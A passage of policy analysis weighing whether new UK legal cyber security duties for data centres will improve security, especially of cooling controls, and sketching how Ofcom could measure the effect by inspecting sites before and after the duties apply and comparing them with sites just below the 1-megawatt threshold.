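
The best argument for legal duties is that voluntary measures had already been tried and had not been enough. The most relevant evidence is the gaps that the government reported in 2023 after inspections and voluntary audits, because companies that volunteer for an audit are likely to be better than average, while those with the worst plant rooms have little reason to let auditors in. The department's impact assessment also pointed out that only 12% of British businesses had heard of two of the government's main sources of cyber security advice, but this is weak evidence about data centres, which are far more technical than the average business.

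The techUK members who saw no unaddressed risk know their own sites better than officials do, but they have a financial interest in the answer. For cooling controls in particular, neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute, such as how many sites have chillers that can be reached from the office network.

The duties will probably speed up improvements at companies that would otherwise have put them off, as the British survey, the regulators' improvement plans and the extra spending all suggest. The effect on cooling controls is much less certain, because a company can improve its policies, its board's attention to security and its office network without changing anything in the plant room.

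In Britain, Ofcom could still measure this properly by inspecting a sample of sites before the new duties apply and again two years later. It could count the remote connections that operators leave permanently open and time how long staff take to restore cooling by hand. It could also compare these sites with data centres just below the 1-megawatt threshold, which are similar to those just above it but would normally have no duties. Their operators would have to agree to take part, so the sample might again include too many careful ones.
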